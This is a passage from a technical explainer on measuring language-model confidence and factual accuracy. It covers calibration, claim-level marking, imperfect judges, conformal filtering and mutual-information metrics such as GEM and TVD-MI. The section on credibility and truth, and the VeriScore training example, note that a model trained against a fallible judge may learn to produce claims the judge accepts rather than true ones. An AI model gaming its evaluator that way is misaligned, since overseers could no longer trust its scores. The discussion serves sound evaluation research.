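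Srey and colleagues also show that a popular score, the entropy of a model's token probabilities, can carry almost no information about whether its answer is correct. For example, a model might choose at random between one right and one wrong answer that differ at a single token, and be certain of every other token. The entropy is then the same whichever answer the model writes, so it can't help a reader tell them apart.

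One study tested how much real confidence scores can be improved, using ten scores from five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. For each score, a small neural network trained on marked answers turned the score into a probability of being correct. With Ministral-3-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the average ECE of the ten scores fell from 0.33 to 0.06, while the average AUROC rose only from 0.64 to 0.70.

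Two results for Gemma-2-9B show what such a correction can and can't do. One score tracks how the model's internal representations change from layer to layer, and the other is P(True):

| Score and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer changes, PopQA | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| P(True), SciQ | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the layer score ranked wrong answers above right ones, like Inverted, and the network learned to reverse the ranking. The correction added no information, by the data-processing inequality, so the original score must already have contained all the information behind the corrected AUROC of 0.82. On SciQ, P(True) became well calibrated, but its AUROC stayed at chance level, much like Constant's. This suggests that P(True) had little information to recover, though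 a more flexible network might have found some. Srey and colleagues often improved AUROC by combining two different scores, since the second may contain information that the first lacks.

Their results also show that mutual information relies on a strong assumption, that readers know the code. The layer score that ranked Gemma's answers backwards on PopQA had an AUROC of 0.75 with Qwen-3-4B on the same questions, so a reader who had learned to reverse the score for Gemma would be misled by reversing it for Qwen. The code also changes between subjects. When Srey and colleagues trained the corrections for Ministral-3-8B on SciQ and applied them to PopQA, average ECE still fell by 19 percentage points, but average AUROC was 6 points lower than with the uncorrected scores.

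## Marking the claims in an open-ended answer

In the examples so far, every claim came with an outcome. A biography written by a model comes with neither a list of claims nor their outcomes, so an evaluator has to produce both before calculating any of the measures.

Suppose a model is asked about Marie Curie and writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She was one of the most inspiring scientists of her age. In 1903 she won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering radium, and she won a second prize in 1911."

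The evaluator first splits this into claims that each state one fact, then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the paragraph. "She won a second prize in 1911" lacks a name, and on its own it could mean that she came second, so it becomes "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911". The evaluator drops anything nobody can check, looks for evidence about the rest, and marks each claim:

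| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Confirmed | 1 |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Confirmed | 1 |
| Marie Curie was one of the most inspiring scientists of her age | An opinion | Dropped |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Confirmed | 1 |
| Marie Curie won the 1903 prize for discovering radium | That prize was for research on radiation; the 1911 prize recognised radium | 0 |
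| Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911 | Confirmed | 1 |

Four of the five remaining claims are true, so the answer's precision, the share of its claims that are true, is 80%.

This procedure became popular with FActScore (2023), which checks claims in biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) has a language model search the web for evidence instead. VeriScore (2024) also uses web searches and extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

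Language models now often do most of the marking. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split answers into claims, remove subjective ones and compare the rest with the relevant Wikipedia article. Two of the researchers checked 410 of the extracted claims by hand. Only one misrepresented the original answer, 13 didn't make sense on their own, and the model had missed three claims, so splitting text accurately seems to be the easier part of the task.

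### Why precision is hard to compare

The same text can have different precision depending on how finely the evaluator splits it. The Curie paragraph has two checkable sentences, one of which contains an error, so its precision by sentence is 50%. If the evaluator splits the claim about the 1903 prize into three (she won a Nobel Prize, it was in physics, and it was in 1903), six of seven claims are true and precision is 86%. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct, but only 46% of the sentences were. Precision figures are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same method to split the texts into claims.

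Precision also ignores omissions. VeriScore adds a measure of recall, which Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, define using the number of correct claims expected in an answer of that kind, $K$. If $S$ of an answer's $n$ claims have support,

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The final score, $F_1$, is low if either precision $P$ or recall $R$ is low. With $K = 10$, three answers would score as follows:

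| Answer | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, 2 of them false | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 claims, both true | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The first answer plus 30 trivial true claims | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Recall penalises short answers but not padded ones, since trivial claims raise both precision and recall. To discourage padding, an evaluator would have to drop trivial claims or give them less weight.

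This kind of recall also doesn't depend on which facts an answer includes. The Curie paragraph omits that she shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, but adding that fact would earn the same credit as adding any other true claim. Detecting a particular omission requires a list of the facts a good answer should contain.

Including recall in the score can change which training method looks best. Luo and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained to decline when it was likely to be wrong. Its average $F_1$ on five benchmarks was 30.2 out of 100, compared with 65.6 for the original model. If they had measured only precision, the same training could have looked like an improvement.

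### Treating the answer as the unit

Claims from the same answer tend to be wrong together, as in the earlier examples with biographies, and splitting can make this worse. The splitting instructions that Bouchard and colleagues used include an example that turns a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. One is that he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission, and another is the same claim with "in 1969" added. If the sentence had said "Apollo 12", that single mistake would have made both claims false.

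The 500 biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash contain about 10,900 claims, or about 22 each. If the correctness of claims within the same biography had a correlation of 0.2, they would estimate accuracy about as precisely as 2,100 independent claims.

The safest approach is to sample whole answers rather than individual claims. To estimate a standard error, the evaluator can draw 500 answers at random from the 500, allowing repeats and keeping each answer's claims together, then recalculate the measure. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the measure varies. An evaluator who recalibrates confidences on one set of claims and tests them on another should put all the claims from an answer in the same set, because otherwise the same mistake could appear in both.

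The evaluator must also choose whether to pool the claims from all answers or average the precision of each answer. If one answer has 30 true claims out of 30 and another has 5 out of 10, pooled precision is 87.5% but average precision is 75%. Pooled precision is the probability that a claim chosen at random from all the answers is true, while average precision is the expected fraction of true claims in an answer chosen at random.

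AUROC has a similar problem. If a model gives high confidence to every claim about famous people and low confidence to every claim about obscure ones, its pooled AUROC may be high even though its confidence can't identify the false claims within any one biography. For someone reading a single biography, the relevant AUROC is calculated from pairs of claims in the same answer.

### The effect of an imperfect judge

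The judge, whether a person or a model, will sometimes give the wrong mark. Suppose it correctly marks 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, and consider Calibrated's group A, where 90% of the claims are true. The judge marks as true 90% of those claims and 10% of the false ones, so the share that appears true is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

In group B, the share that appears true is 0.18 instead of 0.1. Calibrated's confidences haven't changed, but every measure gets worse:

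| Measure for Calibrated | Correct marks | Judge with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.154 |
| AUROC | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Mutual information | 0.531 bits | 0.320 bits |

The calibration gap of 0.08 is entirely due to the judge. A forecaster that said 0.82 and 0.18 instead would appear perfectly calibrated, although its real ECE would be 0.08. Scoring against the judge's marks therefore favors a forecaster that predicts those marks over one that predicts whether the claims are true.

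*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) shows that if half the claims are true and a random share $\varepsilon$ of the marks are wrong, an AUROC of $A$ falls by about $\varepsilon\,|2A-1|$ on average. With 10% of marks wrong, a perfect AUROC of 1 is measured as 0.9, while a chance-level AUROC stays at 0.5.

Random errors of this kind bring AUROC scores closer together without changing their expected order, but errors related to the confidences can change that order. For example, if the judge tends to accept short claims and a confidence measure is higher for short claims, that measure will look better than it is.

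Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o re-mark samples of claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had marked, and the two agreed on 89% to 92% of them. If the judges were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 94% to 96% of the time. But two language models may share misconceptions, in which case they could agree just as often and be less accurate.

Both judges were also told to reject any claim that the Wikipedia article didn't support, so a true claim missing from the article counted as an error.

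### Correcting the marks by hand

An evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates by checking a random sample of claims by hand. Let $a$ be the share of true claims that the judge marks as true and $b$ the share of false claims that it marks as true. If the real share of true claims in a group is $p$, the share that appears true is $q = ap + b(1-p)$, so

$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

For Calibrated's group A, this gives (0.82 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.9, the correct figure. The evaluator can apply the formula to each confidence group and calculate ECE or mutual information from the corrected shares. The correction doesn't show which individual marks are wrong.

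The correction also depends heavily on the estimates of $a$ and $b$. If they come from 100 true claims and 100 false ones, each has a standard error of 0.03. The corrected share for group A then has a standard error of about 0.034, even if $q$ is known exactly. That is over 40% of the false gap of 0.08 that the correction is meant to remove. If $a$ is close to $b$, the result is almost meaningless, because the formula divides by a number close to zero.

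A second limitation is that the judge's error rates may vary with the model's confidence. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of false claims overall, but half of those in group A, because it makes the same mistakes as the model. The share that appears true in group A is then 0.86, and the formula corrects it to 0.95, which makes Calibrated look underconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by checking claims within each confidence group. If $q_k$ is the share the judge marks as true in group $k$, and the evaluator gives hand marks $h_i$ to $m$ randomly chosen claims that the judge marked $j_i$, the estimate is

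$$\hat p_k = q_k + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(h_i-j_i)$$

The average difference corrects the judge's errors, whatever causes them. But using the judge may add little precision. With 100 hand-checked claims from group A, this estimate has a standard error of at least 0.031, compared with 0.030 for averaging the 100 hand marks. The judge marks 90% of these claims correctly, which is no better than marking them all as true. Multiplying both $q_k$ and $j_i$ by 0.5 lowers the standard error to about 0.023 if the judge has marked a very large number of claims.

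All of this assumes that the hand marks are correct. A person who checks the same Wikipedia article as the judge will repeat any errors in it, so the hand check is most useful if the person uses better evidence.

### Credibility and truth

Some critics object that a judge can only establish whether a claim is credible, meaning that it passes the judge's test, and not whether it is true. They argue that calling the result "truthfulness" is misleading, and that training a model to score well will teach it to make claims the judge accepts.

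One reply is that every measurement of truth relies on evidence, and that a fallible judge is still useful if its error rates are known. Such a judge works well for comparing models that weren't trained against it, but less well after such training, because the errors that remain may be ones it can't detect.

For example, suppose 80% of a model's claims are true and the judge again has 90% accuracy. The judge marks 74% of the claims as true, and the correction recovers the 80%. Training then changes the false claims so that the judge accepts half of them instead of a tenth. The judge now marks 82% of the claims as true, and correcting this with the old error rates gives 90%, although the model is no more accurate. The evaluator has to repeat the hand check on the new outputs to detect this.

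Luo and colleagues used VeriScore both to label training data and to measure the results. Their method labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and trains the model to base its final answer on the reliable ones. It raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 65.6 to 70.6. The model may have become more factual, but we can't rule out from the score alone that it partly learned what VeriScore accepts.

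The objection is strongest where people can't establish the truth either. Checking by hand can't fix that, and an evaluator can report at most that the available evidence supports a claim. Marking claims separately also misses answers that mislead with true statements. For example, "He was never convicted of fraud" may be true of someone who was never accused of it, but it suggests that he was.

### Long answers with known solutions

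Researchers can avoid judge errors by using tasks with a single correct answer that a program can calculate. SALT, a benchmark published by Amit and colleagues in July 2026, does this for long answers. Its main tasks include multiplying matrices, working out what code returns, and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement. The six main tasks contain 1,748 problems with about 55,000 separately marked parts, such as one number in a matrix or one letter of DNA. A program marks a part as correct only if it exactly matches the solution at the same position.

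Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that confidence became less reliable as an answer went on. When they used the unadjusted average probability of a part's tokens as its confidence, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end. Recalibrating the confidences using separate data may correct this problem, since ECE then started high but fell quickly and stayed much lower.

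The way SALT marks answers may explain part of the increase. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, every later letter is one position too early, and SALT will mark most of them wrong. The skip may be the only mistake, and the model's confidence in the other letters may be justified. When Amit and colleagues allowed for skipped and extra parts, measured accuracy rose, especially on logic problems.

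Earlier errors also seem to cause later ones. When about 15% of the preceding parts were wrong, the next part was correct only about half the time. This could be because harder problems produce more errors throughout, so Amit and colleagues tested whether the errors themselves had an effect by editing the models' own DNA answers and having them generate a later letter again. Allowing for changes to the last ten letters, introducing errors lowered the chance of a correct letter by 21 percentage points on average, while fixing errors raised it by 8. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so the earlier mistakes did not change which letter was correct.

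Within a single answer, confidence often barely distinguished correct parts from incorrect ones, and many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Judge errors can't explain these results on matrices and DNA, but the results may not carry over to biographies, where most claims don't have a fixed position and the model has to recall facts instead of computing them.

### Claim-level confidence scores

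Bouchard and colleagues compared several methods of assigning a confidence to each claim in biographies and other factual texts. They tested the methods on texts from five models, each of which wrote 500 biographies and 400 answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

The simplest method that worked well extends the idea of agreement between samples. The evaluator asks the model the same question ten more times, and a smaller language model estimates how likely it is that each new answer implies the claim. If $e_j$ is that probability for answer $j$, the claim's confidence is the average:

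$$c = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} e_j$$

Another family of methods builds a network that links every claim to the answers that imply it, and scores claims by how central they are. Two measures of centrality are closeness, based on how few links separate a claim from everything else in the network, and PageRank, based on how often a random walk along the links visits the claim. A third family, which includes long-form semantic entropy, turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and measures how well the answers agree.

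These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, with a constant forecast of its 72.3% accuracy for comparison:

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other answers | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Network, closeness | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Network, PageRank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
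| Constant forecast | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

PageRank ranks the claims well but has a very high ECE, because its scores add up to 1 over the whole network, so each one is close to 0.

Across the five models and two sets of questions, the best AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Agreement with other answers always had the best score or came within 0.01 of it. This method needs about a third as many comparisons as the network methods. Using more than five extra answers barely improved it.

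Asking questions about each claim did poorly partly because many questions have several correct answers, which is also a problem for semantic entropy with short answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor. A model asked about her profession might correctly answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next. Asking whether she was an actor avoids this problem but gives away the answer.

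The Brier scores are less encouraging. On biographies, using agreement with other answers as the confidence scored better than a constant forecast of the model's accuracy for four of the five models. On the science and geography questions, it scored worse for four models and about the same for the fifth. As with Liu and Wang's results, the confidences would need recalibration before anyone used them as probabilities.

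Confidence scores only need to rank claims correctly to be useful for removing doubtful ones. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the half of the claims with the lowest confidence, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies rose from 72% to about 90%. That would leave about 11 claims per biography. If errors were independent across claims, only $0.9^{11}$, or about 31%, of the biographies would be free of errors.

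### Conformal filtering

In conformal filtering, the evaluator chooses the confidence threshold so that a stated share of whole answers, such as 80%, contain no false claims after filtering. For each of a set of past answers with marked claims, the evaluator finds the highest confidence given to a false claim, or 0 if it has none. Removing every claim at or below that confidence would have left no false claims in the answer.

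Suppose nine past answers have these values, in order:

$$0,\; 0.35,\; 0.40,\; 0.50,\; 0.55,\; 0.60,\; 0.70,\; 0.85,\; 0.95$$

For $N$ past answers and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the value at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this is the eighth value, 0.85, so the evaluator keeps only claims with a confidence above 0.85.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its value is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. In that case, the value is at most 0.85 and the filter removes every false claim. The guarantee requires only that the answers be interchangeable. The confidences don't have to be calibrated, and the claims within an answer don't have to be independent.

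The guarantee doesn't ensure that answers are useful, since an answer with no claims left also counts as error-free. If each of Calibrated's answers contained ten claims from group A, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, about 65% of the answers would contain at least one false claim. Filtering could then guarantee that 80% of answers are error-free only by removing every claim, because the model's confidence doesn't distinguish its true claims from its false ones.

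Real confidence scores have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well six scores identified false claims, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. For Mistral 7B, the best score had an area of 0.36, compared with 0.19 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. Enforcing a strict guarantee would therefore remove many true claims along with the false ones.

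Like calibration, the guarantee is an average over all questions and may not hold for each topic. When Rubashevskii and colleagues set one threshold for questions about inventions and landmarks together, the share of error-free answers met the target overall but was above it for inventions and below it for landmarks.

To address this, they train a small neural network to estimate, from the question, how strict the filter needs to be. They divide each claim's uncertainty score by this estimate, then set a common threshold using answers the network wasn't trained on. The overall guarantee still holds, and the results for inventions and landmarks came much closer to the target, although the method doesn't guarantee that each topic will meet it.

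Finally, "error-free" means that the judge, GPT-4o in this study, marked every remaining claim as true. Suppose each filtered answer contains ten claims, 90% of the answers pass the judge on every claim, and each claim in those passing answers still has an independent 2% chance of being false. Then only $0.9 \times 0.98^{10}$, or about 74%, of all the answers would pass the judge and contain no false claims.

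## Estimating mutual information between texts

Marking claims one at a time reduces an answer to a list of ones and zeros. Mutual information could in principle avoid that step, because it can compare a whole text with another text that contains the facts, but it is difficult to calculate.

For the four example systems, it was enough to count how often each confidence went with each outcome, although counting exaggerates the information on small tests. With texts, it fails completely, because almost every text occurs only once. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 news articles and a summary of each. Every article, every summary and every pair has an observed frequency of 1/1,000, so the estimate is

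$$H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y) = \log_2 1000 + \log_2 1000 - \log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

Shuffling the summaries so that none is paired with its own article still leaves 1,000 different pairs, so the estimate remains 10 bits. It depends only on the number of pairs, not on the content of the texts.

### The limit on guaranteed estimates

An evaluator might estimate only a lower bound on the mutual information, a figure that the true value exceeds with, say, 99% probability. McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that any lower bound reliable for every possible distribution of texts can't be much larger than the logarithm of the sample size.

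Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of matched pairs, such as an article and its own summary, and mismatched pairs, such as an article and a random summary. Suppose an evaluator looks at $N$ mismatched pairs and none of them could pass for a matched pair. If mismatched pairs never do, the information could be enormous. But if one mismatched pair in $N$ is indistinguishable from a matched one, then no pair can be more than $N$ times as common among matched pairs as among mismatched ones, so the information is at most $\log N$. A sample of $N$ mismatched pairs has about a 37% chance of containing no such pair, so the evaluator can't rule out that the information is at most $\log N$.

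*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states this result for an evaluator with separate samples of matched and mismatched pairs. Certifying 30 bits of mutual information takes at least $2^{30}$ (about a billion) pairs of each kind. Yet 30 bits is not much for a text, since that is only enough to pick out one article from a billion.

The billion-pair figure assumes that the evaluator draws the mismatched pairs separately, but someone with $N$ matched pairs can also recombine them into about $N^2$ mismatched ones. For a sample of matched pairs, McAllester and Stratos's theorem gives a higher ceiling on the mutual information that can be certified, $2\ln N + 5$ nats. Certifying 30 bits therefore takes at least about 2,700 pairs, and that many may not be enough. Because the ceiling still grows only with the logarithm of the sample size,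 certifying 120 bits takes at least about $10^{17}$ pairs.

### A difference of two cross-entropies

McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that has no such ceiling because it gives up the guarantee. It uses two language models. One predicts a text $y$ on its own, and the other predicts $y$ after seeing the related text $x$. If $q$ stands for the probabilities they give, the estimate from $N$ pairs is

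$$\hat I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log_2 q(y_i)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log_2 q(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

Each average is a log loss, which in this setting usually goes by the name of cross-entropy. It exceeds the true entropy by the divergence between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. If the excess is $D_0$ for the model that sees only $y$ and $D_1$ for the model that also sees $x$, then on average

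$$\hat I = I + D_0 - D_1$$

Suppose a text has a true entropy of 100 bits, and 70 bits given the related text, so the mutual information is 30 bits. If the models' cross-entropies are 110 and 75 bits, the estimate is 35 bits. If they are 102 and 85 bits, the estimate is 17 bits. The estimate can be too high or too low, and we can't tell which by collecting more test pairs.

To turn the estimate into a lower bound, an evaluator would have to show that the first cross-entropy isn't too high, meaning that no model could predict the texts much more accurately. McAllester and Stratos compare this to proving that superintelligence can't exist.

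In practice the estimator can work well. On simulated data with a true mutual information of 106 nats, it gave 104. A popular method that certifies a lower bound gave 4.85, the natural logarithm of 128, which is the number of samples it used at each step. On real texts, the estimator gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. With the pairs shuffled, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these estimates are off by at least 2.4 and 2.6 bits, but the errors are small compared with 120 and 55. Robertson, Cha and colleagues, in *Implementability of Information Elicitation Mechanisms with Pre-Trained Language Models*, applied the same idea to peer reviews of scientific papers and found that unaltered reviews consistently scored higher than manipulated ones.

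### A reference answer in place of the facts

These estimators compare two texts, so evaluators need a text to stand in for the facts. They use a reference answer, such as an expert's answer to the same question or another reviewer's report on the same paper. They then estimate the mutual information between this reference and the candidate, the text under evaluation.

An imperfect reference can still be useful. Suppose the questions have yes/no answers, each equally likely, and the reference is right 70% of the time. If candidates and the reference make mistakes independently, a candidate that is right 90% of the time agrees with the reference on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of questions.

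| Candidate | Information about the truth | Information about the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.531 bits | 0.075 bits |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.278 bits | 0.042 bits |

The poor reference makes both figures much smaller but leaves the better candidate ahead. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*. If adding noise to candidate H's answers could imitate candidate L's, then H's answers contain at least as much information about the reference as L's, up to estimation error. The proof assumes that the candidate and the reference are independent given the task, so neither writer can have seen the other's text.

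### Four choices behind each metric

In 2026, Xu and colleagues showed that several metrics of this kind differ in only four respects. All of them depend on the ratio

$$r(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

which is how many times likelier the reference $y$ becomes once a reader has seen the candidate $x$. A designer chooses:

- **The information measure.** Ordinary mutual information averages the logarithm of $r$ over matched pairs. A version based on total variation distance depends on how far matched and mismatched pairs differ in probability.
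- **The estimator.** A direct estimator calculates $r$ and puts it into the formula. A variational estimator compares a score for matched pairs with the score for mismatched ones, and may not need the size of $r$ at all.
- **The unit of text.** This can be the token, the single statement or the whole text.
- **The predictor.** A language model can supply token probabilities, or it can answer a question about the two texts.

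Token probabilities only make sense with tokens as the unit, which leaves twelve combinations. Three of them were existing metrics:

| Metric | Information measure | Estimator | Unit | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Ordinary | Direct | Token | Token probabilities |
| GPPM-Judgment | Ordinary | Direct | Statement | Graded answers |
| TVD-MI | Total variation | Variational | Whole text | Yes/no answers |
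| New metric | Total variation | Variational | Statement | Yes/no answers |

### GEM and token probabilities

GEM, which stands for "generative estimator for mutual information", is the difference of cross-entropies with a reference answer as $y$. The score for one candidate is

$$\mathrm{GEM}(x,y) = \log_2 q(y \mid x) - \log_2 q(y)$$

Suppose the reference review is "The proof of Lemma 2 assumes its own conclusion", and a language model gives it a probability of $2^{-50}$. If the model is first given a candidate review that calls the second lemma circular, the probability might rise to $2^{-35}$, for a score of 15 bits. If the candidate only praises the writing, the probability might fall to $2^{-51}$, for a score of −1 bit.

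An earlier metric, GPPM, uses only the first term. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes it as a way of rewarding people for careful reports when nobody can check them. The second term is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't affect which candidate scores best against a given reference. But without it, a short and predictable reference gives everyone a high score. (GPPM-Judgment replaces the token probabilities with a model's graded answers about how strongly the candidate supports each statement.)

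Two reviews of the same paper share its topic and vocabulary even if one is thoughtful and the other is empty. GEM therefore has a language model rewrite both texts in a standard style first. A variant, GEM-S, also shows the predictor a synopsis $z$ of the task, such as the paper's abstract:

$$\text{GEM-S}(x,y,z) = \log_2 q(y \mid x, z) - \log_2 q(y \mid z)$$

GEM-S estimates conditional mutual information, so a review gets little credit for repeating the abstract. To test this, Xu and colleagues took 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and replaced human reviews with ones that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts alone. GPT-4o graded the replacements 0.72 standard deviations higher than the originals. The replacements scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on GEM and 0.57 lower on GEM-S.

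The choice of synopsis can also change whether models or human reviewers score highest. Several large models outscored human reviewers on GEM, and on GEM-S when the synopsis was the abstract. Human reviewers scored highest once the synopsis included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. One likely reason is that the models' reviews repeated the authors' points, which human reviewers tended to leave out.

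The size of the predictor mattered less. The models' rankings were similar whether the probabilities came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters or one with 70 billion (rank correlation 0.93).

### TVD-MI and recognising a match

GEM needs token probabilities, which many evaluators can't obtain. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, describe a method that needs only a yes/no answer. A judge sees two texts and has to say whether they come from the same source. The score is

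$$\text{TVD-MI} = \Pr(\text{“same”} \mid \text{matched pair}) - \Pr(\text{“same”} \mid \text{mismatched pair})$$

If the judge labels 80 of 100 matched pairs and 10 of 100 mismatched pairs "same", the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A judge that labels every pair "same" scores 0.

This score is a lower bound on

$$I_{\mathrm{TV}}(X;Y) = \frac12\sum_{x,y}\big|p(x,y) - p(x)\,p(y)\big|$$

which is the total variation distance between matched and mismatched pairs. As the largest difference over all sets of pairs, it is at least the difference for the set that a judge calls "same". The best possible judge says "same" whenever $r$ is above 1. It never has to estimate how far above 1, so a yes/no answer loses nothing. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that total variation is, apart from a constant factor, the only measure in its family for which a yes/no judge of this kind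 can be optimal.

The logarithmic ceiling disappears because the score is a difference of two proportions, and proportions are easy to estimate. With 100 pairs of each kind, the 0.7 in the example has a standard error of 0.05, so an evaluator could certify a value of at least about 0.6. Robertson and Koyejo extend McAllester and Stratos's argument to total variation and find that with 100 pairs the ceiling is already above 0.9999, out of a possible 1.

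The price is that TVD-MI barely distinguishes a recognisable text from a detailed one. Suppose the sources fall into $k$ equally likely topics, and the only thing candidate and reference have in common is that both reveal the topic. Their total-variation information is $1 - 1/k$ and their ordinary mutual information is $\log_2 k$:

| Topics | Total variation | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.3 bits |
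| 1,000 | 0.999 | 10.0 bits |

Once a judge can recognise nearly every match, any further detail can hardly raise the score.

Robertson and Koyejo tested TVD-MI on translations, summaries and peer reviews in ten datasets. They prompted GPT-4o mini to produce about 30 versions of each text, some faithful and others low-effort or deliberately distorted. They measured how well TVD-MI separated pairs of faithful texts from pairs with one faithful and one bad text. The average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.66 when the same model graded quality with access to the source. On peer reviews, TVD-MI's AUROC was only 0.54. When GPT-4o mini graded the peer reviews without a reference, it rated the bad ones higher.

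They also altered the surface of the texts, for example by changing the case of every fifth character or inserting short codes at regular intervals. On summaries of Reddit posts, TVD-MI's AUROC stayed between 0.71 and 0.76, down from 0.77, while quality grades given with a reference had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.67. But TVD-MI's scores rose slightly under all four alterations. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because these alterations can add features that two texts share. Some of the inserted codes, for instance, depended on the context.

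### Checking statement by statement

The new metric keeps TVD-MI's comparison of matched and mismatched pairs but splits the reference into single statements, much as an evaluator splits an answer into claims. A language model says whether the candidate supports each one. If $s^+$ is the share it supports in the matched reference and $s^-$ the average share it supports in references for other tasks, the score is

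$$\text{score} = s^+ - s^-$$

Suppose the matched reference for a candidate review contains five statements. The candidate supports three of them, and it supports 10% of the statements in reviews of other papers. Its score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A remark such as "the paper is clearly written" adds little to the score because it also supports similar statements in unrelated reviews.

If half the candidate's sentences are deleted, the candidate might support only one statement in the matched reference and none in the other references, so the score falls to 0.2. TVD-MI might not change, because a judge could still tell that both reviews are about the same paper. The expected score is again a lower bound on $I_{\mathrm{TV}}$. Splitting the reference into statements can discard information, but models often judge single statements more reliably than long passages.

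### The guarantee against manipulation

Exact mutual information can't rise when someone alters a candidate without consulting the facts. An estimate can, and the question is by how much. Let $S$ be the metric's score and $X'$ the altered version of a candidate $X$. Suppose the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true information, both for the original texts and for the altered ones. Then

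$$\mathbb{E}[S(X',Y)] \le I(X';Y) + \varepsilon \le I(X;Y) + \varepsilon \le \mathbb{E}[S(X,Y)] + 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the assumption about $\varepsilon$, and the middle step is the data-processing inequality. An alteration can therefore raise the average score by at most $2\varepsilon$, and one that removes more than $2\varepsilon$ of information must lower it. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an alteration that removes 0.15 of information lowers the average score by at least 0.05.

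The guarantee rules nothing out if $2\varepsilon$ is as large as the range of the scores. True total-variation information lies between 0 and 1, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 would allow an alteration to raise a score from 0 to 1. Even a sensible metric can have an $\varepsilon$ this large. If the true information is 0.9 and a weak judge produces a score of 0.3, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.6.

Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ either, because nobody knows the true information. The problem is worse for ordinary mutual information. An evaluator who could certify that a score was within $\varepsilon$ of the truth could subtract $\varepsilon$ to get a certified lower bound, and McAllester and Stratos proved that such a bound can't be large. The assumption also has to hold for every alteration someone might try, including texts unlike any the predictor was trained on. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this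 weakness and say that experiments are therefore essential.

### Degradation and manipulation tests

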